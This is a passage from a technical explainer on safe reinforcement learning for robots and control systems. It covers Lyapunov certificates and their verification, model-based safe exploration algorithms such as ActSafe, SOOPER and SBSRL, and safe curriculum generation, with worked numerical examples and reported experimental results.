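This is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so the device returns to the target from anywhere in that interval. From x = 1.1 it moves further away.

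A learning agent may not know the system's equations. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) starts with a policy that is stable near the target and a statistical model that gives a range of possible outcomes for each action. The agent certifies a region in which the Lyapunov function V decreases for every outcome in the range, and it experiments only with actions that keep the system inside that region. The data narrow the range, so the agent can certify a larger region and improve its policy. As Chow and colleagues describe it, the Lyapunov function guarantees that the agent can return to the region of attraction while exploring.

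In the example, suppose the rate is −x + θx³ and the agent knows only that θ is between 0 and 4. V is certain to decrease when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. If experiments in that interval show that θ is at most 1.5, the agent can extend the interval to about ±0.82. If θ is really 1, more data can never extend it past ±1. A better policy, such as a controller that pulls back twice as hard, changes the rate to −2x + x³ and extends the interval to about ±1.41.

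Experiments near the target are informative about distant states here only because the agent assumes that θ is the same everywhere.

### Training and checking neural certificates

In this example V is simple, but for many robots nobody knows a suitable formula. A neural network can represent V instead, and training usually has four steps:

1. Propose a function V, and often a policy too, by training on sampled states.
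2. Search for a counterexample, a state where V fails to decrease.
3. Add the counterexample to the training data and retrain.
4. When the search finds no more, verify the condition over the whole region.

The last step is necessary because a search can miss a counterexample. A verifier divides the region into boxes and calculates an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each. If the bound is negative, V decreases at all of the infinitely many states in the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again. In the one-dimensional example, take the box from x = 0.4 to x = 0.6. There x² is at least 0.16 and 1 − x² is at least 0.64, so the rate is at most −2 × 0.16 × 0.64, or about −0.2.

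Boxes that contain the target always fail this test, because V stops changing at the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, exclude a small set around the target and prove that a system starting in the larger region enters this set in finite time and stays there. If that set is small enough, this is as good as convergence for most practical purposes.

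Their first training stage samples states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region and enlarges the training area as needed. Purely random sampling works badly. For example, for a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training area, so nearly all random samples would have missed it. The second stage searches for counterexamples and retrains.

Li and colleagues also tested the first stage alone on the cart and on a drone moving in a vertical plane. Under every resulting policy, all sampled trajectories converged in simulation, but none of the certificates passed the counterexample search. When they used both stages, every certificate for the cart passed formal verification.

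### How the size of the system affects verification

Verification time rises steeply with the number of state variables, such as positions, angles and speeds. The table gives Li and colleagues' results. The times are for example runs, and the last column compares average volumes.

| System | State variables | Strongest successful check | Time | Region against the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
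| Six simple systems | 2 | Formal proof of the region | 3–4 seconds each | 2.3–6 times larger |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Formal proof of the region | 21 hours | 330 times larger |
| Drone in a plane | 6 | Formal proof only that the system stays in a set | 58 hours | About 150,000 times larger, without formal proof |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million sampled trajectories | Not reported | No earlier estimate |

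The earlier methods used discrete-time versions of these systems, so the regions can't be compared exactly. The speedup is large for simple systems. An older verifier, dReal, took between two minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable problems and returned no result for the cart.

All the sampled trajectories of the 12-variable drone converged, but longer searches often still found counterexamples to the certificate. Even this system is small for reinforcement learning. The robots in Sikchi and colleagues' tests receive 60 to 104 numbers as input at every step.

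### Systems with random disturbances

Wind or sensor noise can make V rise by chance, so a certificate for a random system requires V to decrease on average, and its guarantee holds with at least a certain probability. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) use such a certificate for the guarantee that a system reaches a goal before it reaches any unsafe state. V must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 in every starting state, and at least β in every unsafe state, and it must decrease on average until the system reaches the goal or an unsafe state.

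The probability of reaching an unsafe state first is then at most 1/β. A higher probability would push the average of V above 1, which is impossible because V starts at 1 or less and decreases on average. If β = 20, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 95%.

Kong and colleagues check the certificate during training. They divide the state space into cells, calculate the worst possible violation of the certificate's conditions in each, and train the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid without a separate verifier. They tested how the method scales by varying the number of state variables in a standard random process, aiming for a 95% guarantee each time.

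| State variables | Cells | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The method's reported practical limit is five variables. It can also train the policy and certificate together. For a three-variable model of a tilt-rotor aircraft, this took 23 hours and guaranteed at least a 95% probability of reaching the goal safely. The aircraft always did so in simulations, so the true probability may be well above 95%.

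A second method checks random samples instead of cells, and handled ten variables in 94 seconds with a million samples. The conditions then hold, with extremely high confidence, everywhere except in a set where a new random sample has at most a 0.013% chance of falling.

That exception can cover a wide region even though its volume is small. If the samples are uniform over a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with 0.013% of its volume has sides 41% as long, and the system could pass through a gap that wide on its way to the goal. Kong and colleagues therefore state that the certified probability applies only if the conditions also hold inside the unchecked set.

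Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, certify convergence to a target. If the Lyapunov function V decreases on average wherever it is below a level c, except at the target, a system starting in state s converges with a probability of at least 1 − V(s)/c. If V(s) is a quarter of c, that probability is at least 75%. They verify one example with two state variables and leave larger systems to future work.

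### When the search for a certificate fails

A search for a certificate can fail because the policy is unsafe, but also because the network is too small, the training stalled, the cells are too coarse, or time ran out. For example, in Kong and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method ran out of memory on the three-variable process, which their own method certified in 11 minutes.

Kong and colleagues' algorithm returns "UNSAT" when it reaches its computing limit without finding a solution, although in logic the term normally means a proof that no solution exists.

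A counterexample shows that V is not a valid certificate, but the policy may still be safe. For example, a pendulum with friction always comes to rest, but its distance from the lowest point increases on every upward swing, so that distance fails as a Lyapunov function. The pendulum's total energy never increases, which makes it a better starting point for a proof. Similarly, the first-stage certificates for Li and colleagues' cart failed even though every sampled trajectory converged.

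Certificates can also be too cautious. Su and colleagues' bound falls to zero at the edge of the certified set, but a system that starts there may still have a good chance of converging. In their example, more than 10% of 10,000 simulated trajectories converged even though they started from a point outside the noise-free system's region of attraction.

A proof that a policy is unsafe must show that the policy itself violates the safety requirement. One accurately calculated trajectory into an unsafe state is enough for a deterministic system, but a CMDP requires a proof that the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit.

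An agent that can't find a Lyapunov certificate for a new policy can keep its safe baseline. It then loses reward and learning time but doesn't violate the constraints. If it often fails to find certificates for safe policies, it improves slowly.

### What a certificate inherits from its model

A certificate proves something about a model of the system, and it can be wrong about the real one. Suppose a designer models the device in the earlier example with the rate −x + x³, when the correct rate is −x + 1.5x³. The certificate covers every x between −1 and 1, but from x = 0.9 the real device moves away from the target at a rate of about 0.19. More computing time wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the verifier uses the same wrong equation.

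The methods make different assumptions. Li and colleagues assume the equations of motion are known and free of noise. Kong and colleagues allow noise but need to know how strong it is in each state. Su and colleagues assume the noise disappears at the target, which would not be true of a drone hovering in wind. Chow and colleagues' policy made their office robot wobble in a way that had not appeared in simulation, probably because the wheels slipped on the floor.

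A cost certificate also limits only the cost its designer chose. Chow and colleagues used collision energy as the cost for the office robot, so even a perfect certificate would let the robot scrape gently along walls.

A designer can protect against errors in the model by certifying a policy for a range of models, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do. If θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, the certified interval shrinks from ±1 to ±0.82, and the guarantee holds for the real device if its θ is in that range. A wider range is more likely to include the real system but leaves the agent a smaller region to learn in.

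## Exploring safely with a learned model

An agent can narrow the range of possible models by collecting data. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this to enlarge a Lyapunov certificate. Later algorithms do it to keep expected cost within the limit d in every training episode, and they repeat the same four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model of the environment to all the data so far. For each state and action, it gives a predicted next state and an error bar.
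2. Keep every model of the environment that stays within the error bars. These are the plausible models.
3. Choose a policy that meets the cost limit in all the plausible models.
4. Run that policy for an episode and add its data. The error bars shrink, which rules out some models and lets more policies pass the test.

If the true environment is one of the plausible models, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in the true environment. This guarantee therefore requires the error bars to be correct even for actions the agent has never taken. As in the two-environment argument, data alone can't ensure this, so the proofs assume that the environment is smooth.

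Wendl and colleagues define the plausible models after n episodes as

$$\mathcal{F}_n=\big\{f:\ |f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and action } a\big\}$$

where μ_n is the predicted next state, σ_n the uncertainty of the prediction, and β_n a multiplier that sets the width of the error bars. The model is well calibrated if the true dynamics stay inside the error bars in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The uncertainty σ_n covers only what the agent could still learn. Random disturbances such as gusts of wind remain however much data it has.

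The proofs use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose error bars are narrow near the data and wide far from it. The user supplies a kernel, a function that determines how similar the predictions for two inputs should be. The user also supplies a bound B on the "RKHS norm" of the true dynamics, which measures how complicated they are relative to the kernel. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the multiplier

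$$\beta_n = B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_{nT}+1+\ln(d_x/\delta)\big)}$$

where d_x is the number of state variables, T is the number of steps in an episode, and the information gain Γ measures how much nT observations could reveal about the dynamics. With B = 2, Γ = 5, four state variables and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.6. An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either way. These error bars are wider because they have to be right for every state, every action and every episode at once.

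### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

An agent that is pessimistic about cost judges a policy by its highest expected cost in any plausible model. Suppose the cost limit is 1 and a policy has expected costs of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 in three plausible models. The agent rejects the policy because 1.2 exceeds the limit, even though the average of the three is 0.8.

Optimism about reward means judging a policy by its highest plausible reward. If the plausible models predict rewards of 4, 6 and 9, an optimistic agent uses 9. If that estimate is too high, the agent finds out by running the policy and loses only some reward. An agent that underestimated the reward might never run the policy and correct its mistake. Optimism about cost would also lead to informative trials, but some would exceed the cost limit.

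Experiments support pessimism. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested its algorithm on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The algorithm incurred no cost over ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the mean prediction was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no cost constraint. Vignola and colleagues ran a similar comparison over five training runs with different random seeds. Their algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode of both tasks, while the version based on the mean violated it in both.

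Pessimism also has a price. In the first experiment, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the two unsafe algorithms.

### Why the safe set has to grow on purpose

The safe set contains the policies that meet the limit in every plausible model. It can leave out the best policy, and an agent that simply picks the highest reward within the set may never add it. Suppose a delivery robot has a limit of 1 and three policies:

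| Policy | Reward | True cost | Highest plausible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved road | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gravel, slowly | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gravel, fast | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

A greedy robot always takes the paved road. It learns nothing about gravel, so the highest plausible cost of driving fast there stays at 1.5 and the robot keeps earning 5 per episode. If it drove slowly on gravel for four episodes, the data might lower that figure to 0.95. The robot would lose 8 in reward over those episodes and then gain 5 in every later episode.

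Optimism about reward does not solve this. An optimistic robot would still choose the paved road, which earns 5, even if the slow gravel policy could plausibly earn 3.5. The agent needs a separate reason to collect data that could make the safe set larger.

This idea comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt searches for good values of a few parameters, such as the gains of a controller. It uses Gaussian processes to predict how well each setting performs and how safe it is. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that SafeOpt tries only settings that are safe with high probability.

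SafeOpt-type methods have worked on real machines, but As and colleagues say they are hard to scale beyond a few parameters. Their own neural network policy for camera images has 750,000 parameters. The newer algorithms avoid searching over parameters by modelling how the environment moves from state to state. The agent can then estimate the cost of any policy by simulating it.

### ActSafe: explore first, then earn reward

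ActSafe ignores reward for a fixed number of episodes. In each one, it picks the safe policy that should visit the states and actions with the widest error bars. It then maximises reward within the enlarged safe set.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. After the exploration phase, the agent can also find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best in a "reachable" set. This set contains the policies the agent could certify as safe in a given number of expansion steps if it knew the dynamics to within a small error. A better policy may exist outside this set, for example on the far side of an unsafe region.

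The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length, so doubling T multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. The theoretical algorithm also expands in tiny steps, adding a policy when a smoothness bound shows that its cost is close enough to that of a safe one. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the maximum cost per step is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both dynamics and cost change by at most one unit per unit of action. The bound on the difference in cost between two policies then reaches 1 when they differ by only about 0.00001 in each action.

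The practical version drops this step and tests policies directly against the plausible models. As and colleagues compared it with a greedy agent in three Safety Gym tasks where the agent gets little or no reward until it is near its goal. ActSafe earned substantially more reward in all three and exceeded the limit only once, in the task of driving to a goal.

A constraint can speed up learning. In a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe explored for a million steps and then learned to swing up the pole. OPAX, which had no constraint, failed after a million exploratory steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller space ActSafe had to explore, which still contained the rewarding states. The advantage would disappear if the most informative states were unsafe.

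### SOOPER: hand over to a safe policy

An agent that ignores reward during exploration may perform very badly in that phase. SOOPER, the algorithm in Wendl and colleagues' paper, earns reward from the start. It needs a safe prior policy, and at every step it adds up two numbers:

- the cost so far in this episode
- a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe prior policy until the end.

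If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose a car has to drive past some tyres to a goal, and the limit is 10. The example ignores discounting.

| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost | Total | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | New policy |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | New policy |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | New policy |
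| 4 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 | Safe prior |

The car scrapes a tyre at step 2, for a cost of 2, and another at step 3, for a cost of 1. At step 4, the new policy proposes driving through an unfamiliar gap between two tyres. The total would be 10.5, so the prior policy takes over and drives around them. If that adds another 2, the episode ends with a total cost of 5.

The car can usually switch to the prior policy without exceeding the cost limit because it planned for the switch one step earlier. The total of 8 at step 3 already included the cost of switching at step 4. After the episode, the agent adds the new data to its model. If the data narrow the error bars around the gap, the same action may pass the test next time.

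Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov allowance depends only on the current state. SOOPER also counts the cost so far, so an agent that has been lucky may take more risk later in the episode. This appears to leave a gap in the safety proof. Suppose the limit is 1, the agent knows the dynamics exactly, and the prior policy has no cost if it drives from the start. The new policy's first action leads to one of two places with equal probability:

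- a narrow passage, where even the safest policy costs 1.8
- an open area, where the prior policy costs nothing.

The expected cost of this action followed by the prior policy is 0.9, so the action passes. In the narrow passage, the prior policy takes over and incurs 1.8. In the open area, the cost so far is still zero, so the agent may take a second action that costs 0.9. The agent's overall expected cost is therefore (1.8 + 0.9)/2 = 1.35, above the limit.

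The proof bounds the cost of a handover by averaging over both outcomes. But in this example the agent hands over only after the bad outcome. After the good one, it incurs extra cost, so the good outcome no longer offsets the bad one. A stricter rule would calculate how much each action adds to the prior policy's expected cost and keep the sum of these increases within the slack. The first action would then use 0.9 of the available 1, leaving too little for the second.

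SOOPER trains the new policy in the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives the lowest reward that the prior policy could plausibly earn from there, so it learns to avoid a handover whenever it can earn more by driving on. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending, the agent continued to incur high costs in both tasks they tested.

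The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which makes the safe set grow while it works on its task. The proven bound on total lost reward over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2)√N. This bound grows more slowly than N only if the information gain Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), and whether Γ does so depends on the kernel.

The theorem also requires the prior policy to be at least as safe as the optimal one from every state, including states that only the new policy would reach. If it is not, the agent may find only the best policy from which the prior can still recover safely.

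### SBSRL: test every sampled model

In continuous problems, finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is usually intractable. ActSafe approximates this search in practice, and SOOPER replaces it with a penalty on uncertainty. SBSRL, which Vignola and colleagues introduced in May 2026, draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly lower cost limit in each. With enough draws, at least one model is probably very close to the true environment, and the lower limit allows for the remaining difference between them.

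SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. Suppose the agent has to collect at least 2 units of uncertainty per episode, measured by adding up σ_n along its predicted path. The agent uses the policy with the highest reward if that policy would collect 3, but has to choose a more informative one if it would collect only 1. When none of the safe policies can collect 2, the model is accurate enough for all of them and exploration ends. In the pendulum task, SBSRL learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before seeking reward.

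The theorem requires an enormous number of samples. The number M has to satisfy

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p=e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2+\varphi\right)}$$

where p is a lower bound on the chance that one draw is close enough to the true dynamics, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With four state variables, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, M is about 490,000. With B = 4, it is about 13 quadrillion.

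Even these figures are optimistic, because φ = 1 is far too small for most problems. For 100-step episodes with a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a safe policy whose cost is 1 below the limit, the closest draw must be within 0.000005 of the true dynamics everywhere. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

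The table compares the three algorithms. The authors of each claim safety in every training episode with high probability.

| Algorithm | How the safe set grows | Claim about reward |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | The agent seeks only uncertainty for a fixed number of episodes | Final policy close to the best reachable one |
| SOOPER | The agent receives a bonus for uncertainty along with its reward | Total lost reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes |
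| SBSRL | The agent has to collect a minimum amount of uncertainty | Exploration ends after finitely many episodes, with a policy close to the best reachable one |

### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. They trained the prior policies on altered versions of the tasks, for example with weaker motors or a longer pole, and continued training on the originals. SOOPER's largest measured cost during training stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that also stayed within the limit.

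They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost measured the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre and penalised leaving the arena. The prior policy came from an imperfect simulator of the car. Over five seeds, average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. In a second trial, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

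Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a similar car, using three seeds and a prior policy trained on recorded data. It earned more reward than the prior policy and remained safe, while a version that averaged its cost estimates instead of checking each one had higher costs during training.

These trials show that the methods can work on a fast machine with delayed controls, but they include too few runs to establish a low failure rate. Even if all five runs of an algorithm are safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. With three safe runs, it could be as high as 63%. The race-car results are also averages over seeds, which could hide an unsafe run.

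A good prior policy can speed up learning as well as keep it safe. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal that a simulated robot had to reach. Agents that learned the new policy from scratch failed the task within 200 episodes, even when they had a safe policy to fall back on. SOOPER succeeded by starting from a policy trained on the larger goal. An agent that started from the same policy but could respond to danger only by braking stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

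### When the smoothness bound is a guess

All three proofs assume that the user knows B. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers can't currently derive this bound from what they typically know about a system. They may know a motor's maximum torque, for example, but that doesn't determine the norm of a function relative to a kernel.

If the user sets B too low, the plausible models can exclude the true environment. Suppose the error bars extend B units either side of the prediction before any data is collected. If B = 1 and the true value differs from the prediction by 1.5, the true environment is already outside the error bars. ActSafe and SOOPER keep only models that have been plausible in every episode so far, so in theory they can never readmit the true one. The agent may then certify an unsafe policy as safe.

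Researchers have studied this mistake mainly in SafeOpt-type algorithms. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested a misspecified norm and found that an invalid bound can easily lead to safety violations. It recommends that safety not depend on knowing B when any failure is unacceptable. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that SafeOpt has no formal safety guarantee when the user simply picks a fixed value.

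A very high value also causes problems. It widens the error bars, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that the algorithm can get stuck because no new setting looks safe. The earlier example of a robot that gradually raises its speed shows the problems with both low and high values. The robot tried 2.2 metres per second because it assumed that cost rises by at most 0.5 for each additional metre per second. If the true rate is 1, the cost at that speed is 1.6, which exceeds the limit of 1. If the robot instead assumes a rate of 5, it can go no faster than 1.12 metres per second at first, and noise may hide the effect of such a small change.

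Some newer methods estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* does this for SafeOpt-type problems, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a safety proof for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. Estimating the norm removes the need to guess B, but the estimate still depends on assumptions about regions the agent has never visited.

A larger B also makes it harder to find a starting policy, because more models become plausible. SBSRL needs a policy that is safe, with some margin, in every model that is plausible before learning, and SOOPER's prior policy also has to be safe in all of them. If the user increases B to be cautious, there may be no policy that is safe in every plausible model. ActSafe requires only that its starting policies are safe in the real environment, though someone still has to know that they are.

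The evidence on the other assumptions is more encouraging. The proofs assume Gaussian noise added to the next state. Wendl and colleagues instead added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met the limit in all the simulated tasks, with no loss of performance, although its prior policies came from simulations without this noise.

### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

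Gaussian processes are difficult to use with camera images and large datasets, so the practical versions of these algorithms use an ensemble of neural networks that learn the same task separately. The agent treats its model as uncertain where the networks disagree. The table shows which parts of the safety and learning arguments still apply.

| Part of the argument | Gaussian process | Neural ensemble |
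|---|---|---|
| The error bars contain the true dynamics | Proven if the kernel and B are right | Assumed, with some support from experiments |
| A policy that is safe in every plausible model is safe in reality | Holds if the error bars are right | Holds if the error bars are right |
| At least one sampled model is close to the truth | Proven for enough samples | Assumed |
| The agent learns from a limited number of episodes | Proven | Supported only by experiments |

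The safety test works as before, but there is no longer a proof that the error bars cover the model's true error. All the networks may make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state, for example by predicting that a wet floor behaves like a dry one. Their disagreement is then small, so the agent does not act cautiously. Developers can recalibrate the error bars against measured data, but this checks them only where data exist.

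The practical versions also use much less pessimism than the theorems require. SOOPER's theorem multiplies the uncertainty σ_n by

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

and adds the result to the cost of each step. Here γ is the discount factor, σ the size of the random noise, and $\bar{C}$ the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. With $\bar{C}$ = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 6.6 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 20,000. Even an uncertainty of 0.001 would add 20 to a step whose true cost is at most 1. To reduce the uncertainty about one state variable to that level, the agent would need roughly 10,000 measurements of the same action in the same state.

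With a weight this large, the prior policy would take over almost immediately, so developers choose a smaller one by experiment. In ActSafe, As and colleagues treat the weight as an adjustable setting. Wendl and colleagues found that larger weights made SOOPER satisfy the limit more consistently, while smaller ones earned more reward. A weight that works on the tested tasks is not guaranteed to be large enough for a new task.

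The agent also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem to find a safe policy. ActSafe penalises policies more heavily as their estimated cost approaches the limit. In theory, this keeps every intermediate policy within the limit, but only if the estimates have no systematic error, and As and colleagues can't guarantee that with neural networks. When they replaced this method with a Lagrangian one, the agent exceeded the limit during training, even though it used the same kind of model and the same initial data.

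An untrained network cannot predict which actions are safe, so ActSafe begins its main image-based tests with 200,000 steps in which nothing penalises unsafe behaviour. These steps make up 200 episodes, or 4% of the training data. In the paper, As and colleagues compare this phase to collecting data under supervision, where a person could prevent serious harm. After this phase, ActSafe had far fewer violations across ten seeds than the other methods, with slightly less reward than the best of them. A measure of constraint violation regret for the whole run would also have to include the first 200 episodes.

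A developer can move this phase into a simulator. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained an agent for 300,000 steps in a simulated environment, then changed the motor strength and floor friction. The agent remained safe after the change when it used pessimism and the optimisation method that penalises high-cost policies, but not always without them. Pessimism sometimes reduced its reward. A less accurate simulator requires more pessimism, so the agent learns more slowly after the transfer.

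## Training that starts from unsafe tasks

ActSafe's image-based agent was first trained without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. For an agent with many tasks to learn, a developer can reduce such early harm with a curriculum that begins with safer tasks. A curriculum can also make learning much faster, but it may lead the agent into danger if it ignores the safety constraints. Even a curriculum that accounts for them still has to find tasks the agent can do safely.

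### How a curriculum speeds learning

An agent learns slowly when it rarely earns a reward. Suppose a robot must choose between two exits at each of 12 junctions, and only one sequence of choices leads to the goal. A robot that chooses at random reaches the goal once in 2¹², or 4,096, episodes on average, and the other episodes give it no reward to learn from. A curriculum could begin with the goal just after the first junction, where a random choice succeeds half the time. Once the robot has learned that choice, the curriculum can move the goal to just after the second junction, and it again succeeds about half the time.

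Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, consider the benefit particularly obvious in tasks with such rare rewards. They study curricula that gradually turn an easy task distribution into the target one, and that move on only while the agent performs well enough. Some earlier methods, including SPDL (self-paced deep reinforcement learning), measure performance by the average return over all current tasks. This average can hide failures, just as an average cost can. If the agent always succeeds on easy tasks and always fails on target tasks, it succeeds 60% of the time on a mixture of 60% easy and 40% target tasks. A method that requires a 60% success rate could use this mixture and skip every task of intermediate difficulty.

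Klink and colleagues' own method, CURROT, applies the requirement to each task separately. It chooses the next distribution ϱ by solving

$$\min_{\varrho}\; W(\varrho,\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_r^{\pi}(x)\ge r_0\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the support of } \varrho,\quad\text{and}\quad W(\varrho,\varrho_+)\le w$$

Here φ is the target distribution, r₀ the lowest acceptable expected return, and ϱ₊ the distribution of contexts in which the agent has recently done well. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance that tasks move when one distribution is turned into the other.

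The last condition caps how far the distribution can move in one update. If w is 1.25, moving every goal by ten units takes at least eight updates, provided each update starts where the last one succeeded. The cap keeps new tasks close to ones the agent can already do, where estimates of its return are more reliable. But a narrow first distribution violates the coverage assumption behind some proofs about final policies, because the context is in effect part of the starting state.

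### Why CURROT places goals inside hazards

In Koprulu and colleagues' maze, hazards lie between the agent's starting corner and the target goals along the top. A safe route goes up the right side. CURROT compares goals by their coordinates, so it moves them from the bottom row straight up into the hazards. Moving them sideways would bring them no closer to the top.

The condition on return does not prevent training from starting with unsafe tasks. Koprulu and colleagues point out that the agent can earn a high return on goals in the hazards, because these are closer to the start than goals along the top. The optimisation does not include cost.

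The agent itself takes cost into account because it learns with PPO-Lagrangian. With a cost limit of zero, it can't reach a goal deep inside a hazard without breaking the limit. Koprulu and colleagues say the agent may either cross the hazards and incur high costs or stay out and fail the task. A goal inside a hazard is harmless only if the agent can get close enough to succeed while staying outside the hazard.

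There are two simple ways to add cost to CURROT, and each has a weakness. One subtracts expected cost from expected return and applies the threshold to the difference, so a high return can make up for a violation. With a threshold of 0.6, a task with an expected return of 0.9 and an expected cost of 0.25 passes. The other replaces the condition on return with one on cost, so an agent can pass by standing still outside the hazards, without learning anything.

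### Safe Curriculum Generation

Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), Koprulu and colleagues' method, keeps the condition on return and adds a separate one on cost. In every context in the support, the current policy's estimated cost must be at most a threshold c₀. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 20 or 40 contexts, depending on the environment, and run the policy in each.
2. Update the policy with PPO-Lagrangian.
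3. Place each context in a success buffer or a failure buffer, according to its measured return or cost.
4. Use both buffers to estimate the policy's return and cost in other contexts, and solve for the next distribution.

The cost limit is zero in all the experiments, but the threshold c₀ is 0.25 in the maze and 1 in the other environments. Entering the hazardous area in the maze adds a cost of 0.25, so the curriculum can keep a task in which the agent does this about once per episode. The condition therefore bounds the cost of each task but does not guarantee that the agent meets the cost limit in that task.

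Early in training, there may be no context in which the agent meets both conditions, in which case no distribution satisfies them. SCG therefore changes its definition of success over three phases of training.

SCG prioritises safety first. In this phase, a context counts as successful if its cost is no higher than the median cost in the success buffer. SCG builds ϱ₊ from bell-shaped distributions centred on the buffer's contexts, with more weight on those with lower costs. The phase ends when the median cost falls to c₀.

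Training then focuses on performance. A context now counts as successful if its return is at least the buffer's median, and the weights shift towards contexts with high returns. This phase ends when the median return reaches r₀.

SCG then moves the successful contexts towards the target distribution. It uses these contexts themselves and no longer spreads ϱ₊ around them. To count as successful, a context must now have a return of at least r₀ and a cost of at most c₀, though the paper's pseudocode compares both with the medians instead.

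SCG can change the weights gradually within the first two phases, which Koprulu and colleagues call annealing. In the box-pushing environment, the weight on low cost starts at 100% and falls to 75% over ten rounds, with the rest going to high return.

### Results in three environments

The main tests use three environments.

| Environment | Task | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-maze | Move to a goal past hazards | 10 |
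| Safety-goal | Drive a simulated car to a goal, using distance sensors | 5 |
| Safety-push | Push a box to a goal, in a layout with a dead end | 5 |

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with SPDL, CURROT and CURROT's two modified versions. They also tested an agent that trained only on the target tasks, as well as PLR, GoalGAN and ALP-GMM, which favour tasks from which the agent seems likely to learn most. Every agent used PPO-Lagrangian.

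SCG's final policies had zero median cost and the highest median success rate across runs in all three environments. CURROT's final policies also had zero median cost, but they matched SCG's median success rate only in the maze, where both reached every goal. The agent without a curriculum had its best results in safety-goal, which gives frequent rewards. A fourth environment, safety-passage, produced similar results over five runs.

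According to the paper, SCG had the lowest constraint violation regret among methods whose final policies had zero cost and the highest success rate. Without that restriction, SCG would not rank first in the maze. The agent without a curriculum had the lowest regret there, and the two modified versions of CURROT had about the same regret as SCG or less, but none of the three learned the task reliably. An agent that barely moves also has low regret. In the other two environments, only SCG met both conditions, so there was no other method to compare it with.

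Koprulu and colleagues also tested SCG in safety-push with parts removed. Removing the safety phase raised regret only slightly but left several runs with unsafe final policies. With neither of the first two phases, the agent learned most slowly and had the highest regret. Removing only the performance phase kept regret about as low as with the full method but slowed learning a little.

Tightening the cost condition by lowering c₀ from 1 to 0.5 did not make the results consistently safer. Regret fell in some runs but varied much more, and several final policies had non-zero cost. This may be because the stricter condition leaves the agent fewer tasks to learn from. A developer therefore can't assume that setting c₀ to the cost limit will make the agent safer.

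Changing the learning algorithm did not remove the need for a curriculum. In safety-push, CPO and two related algorithms had high regret when trained directly on the target tasks, and several of their runs failed to learn an optimal policy.

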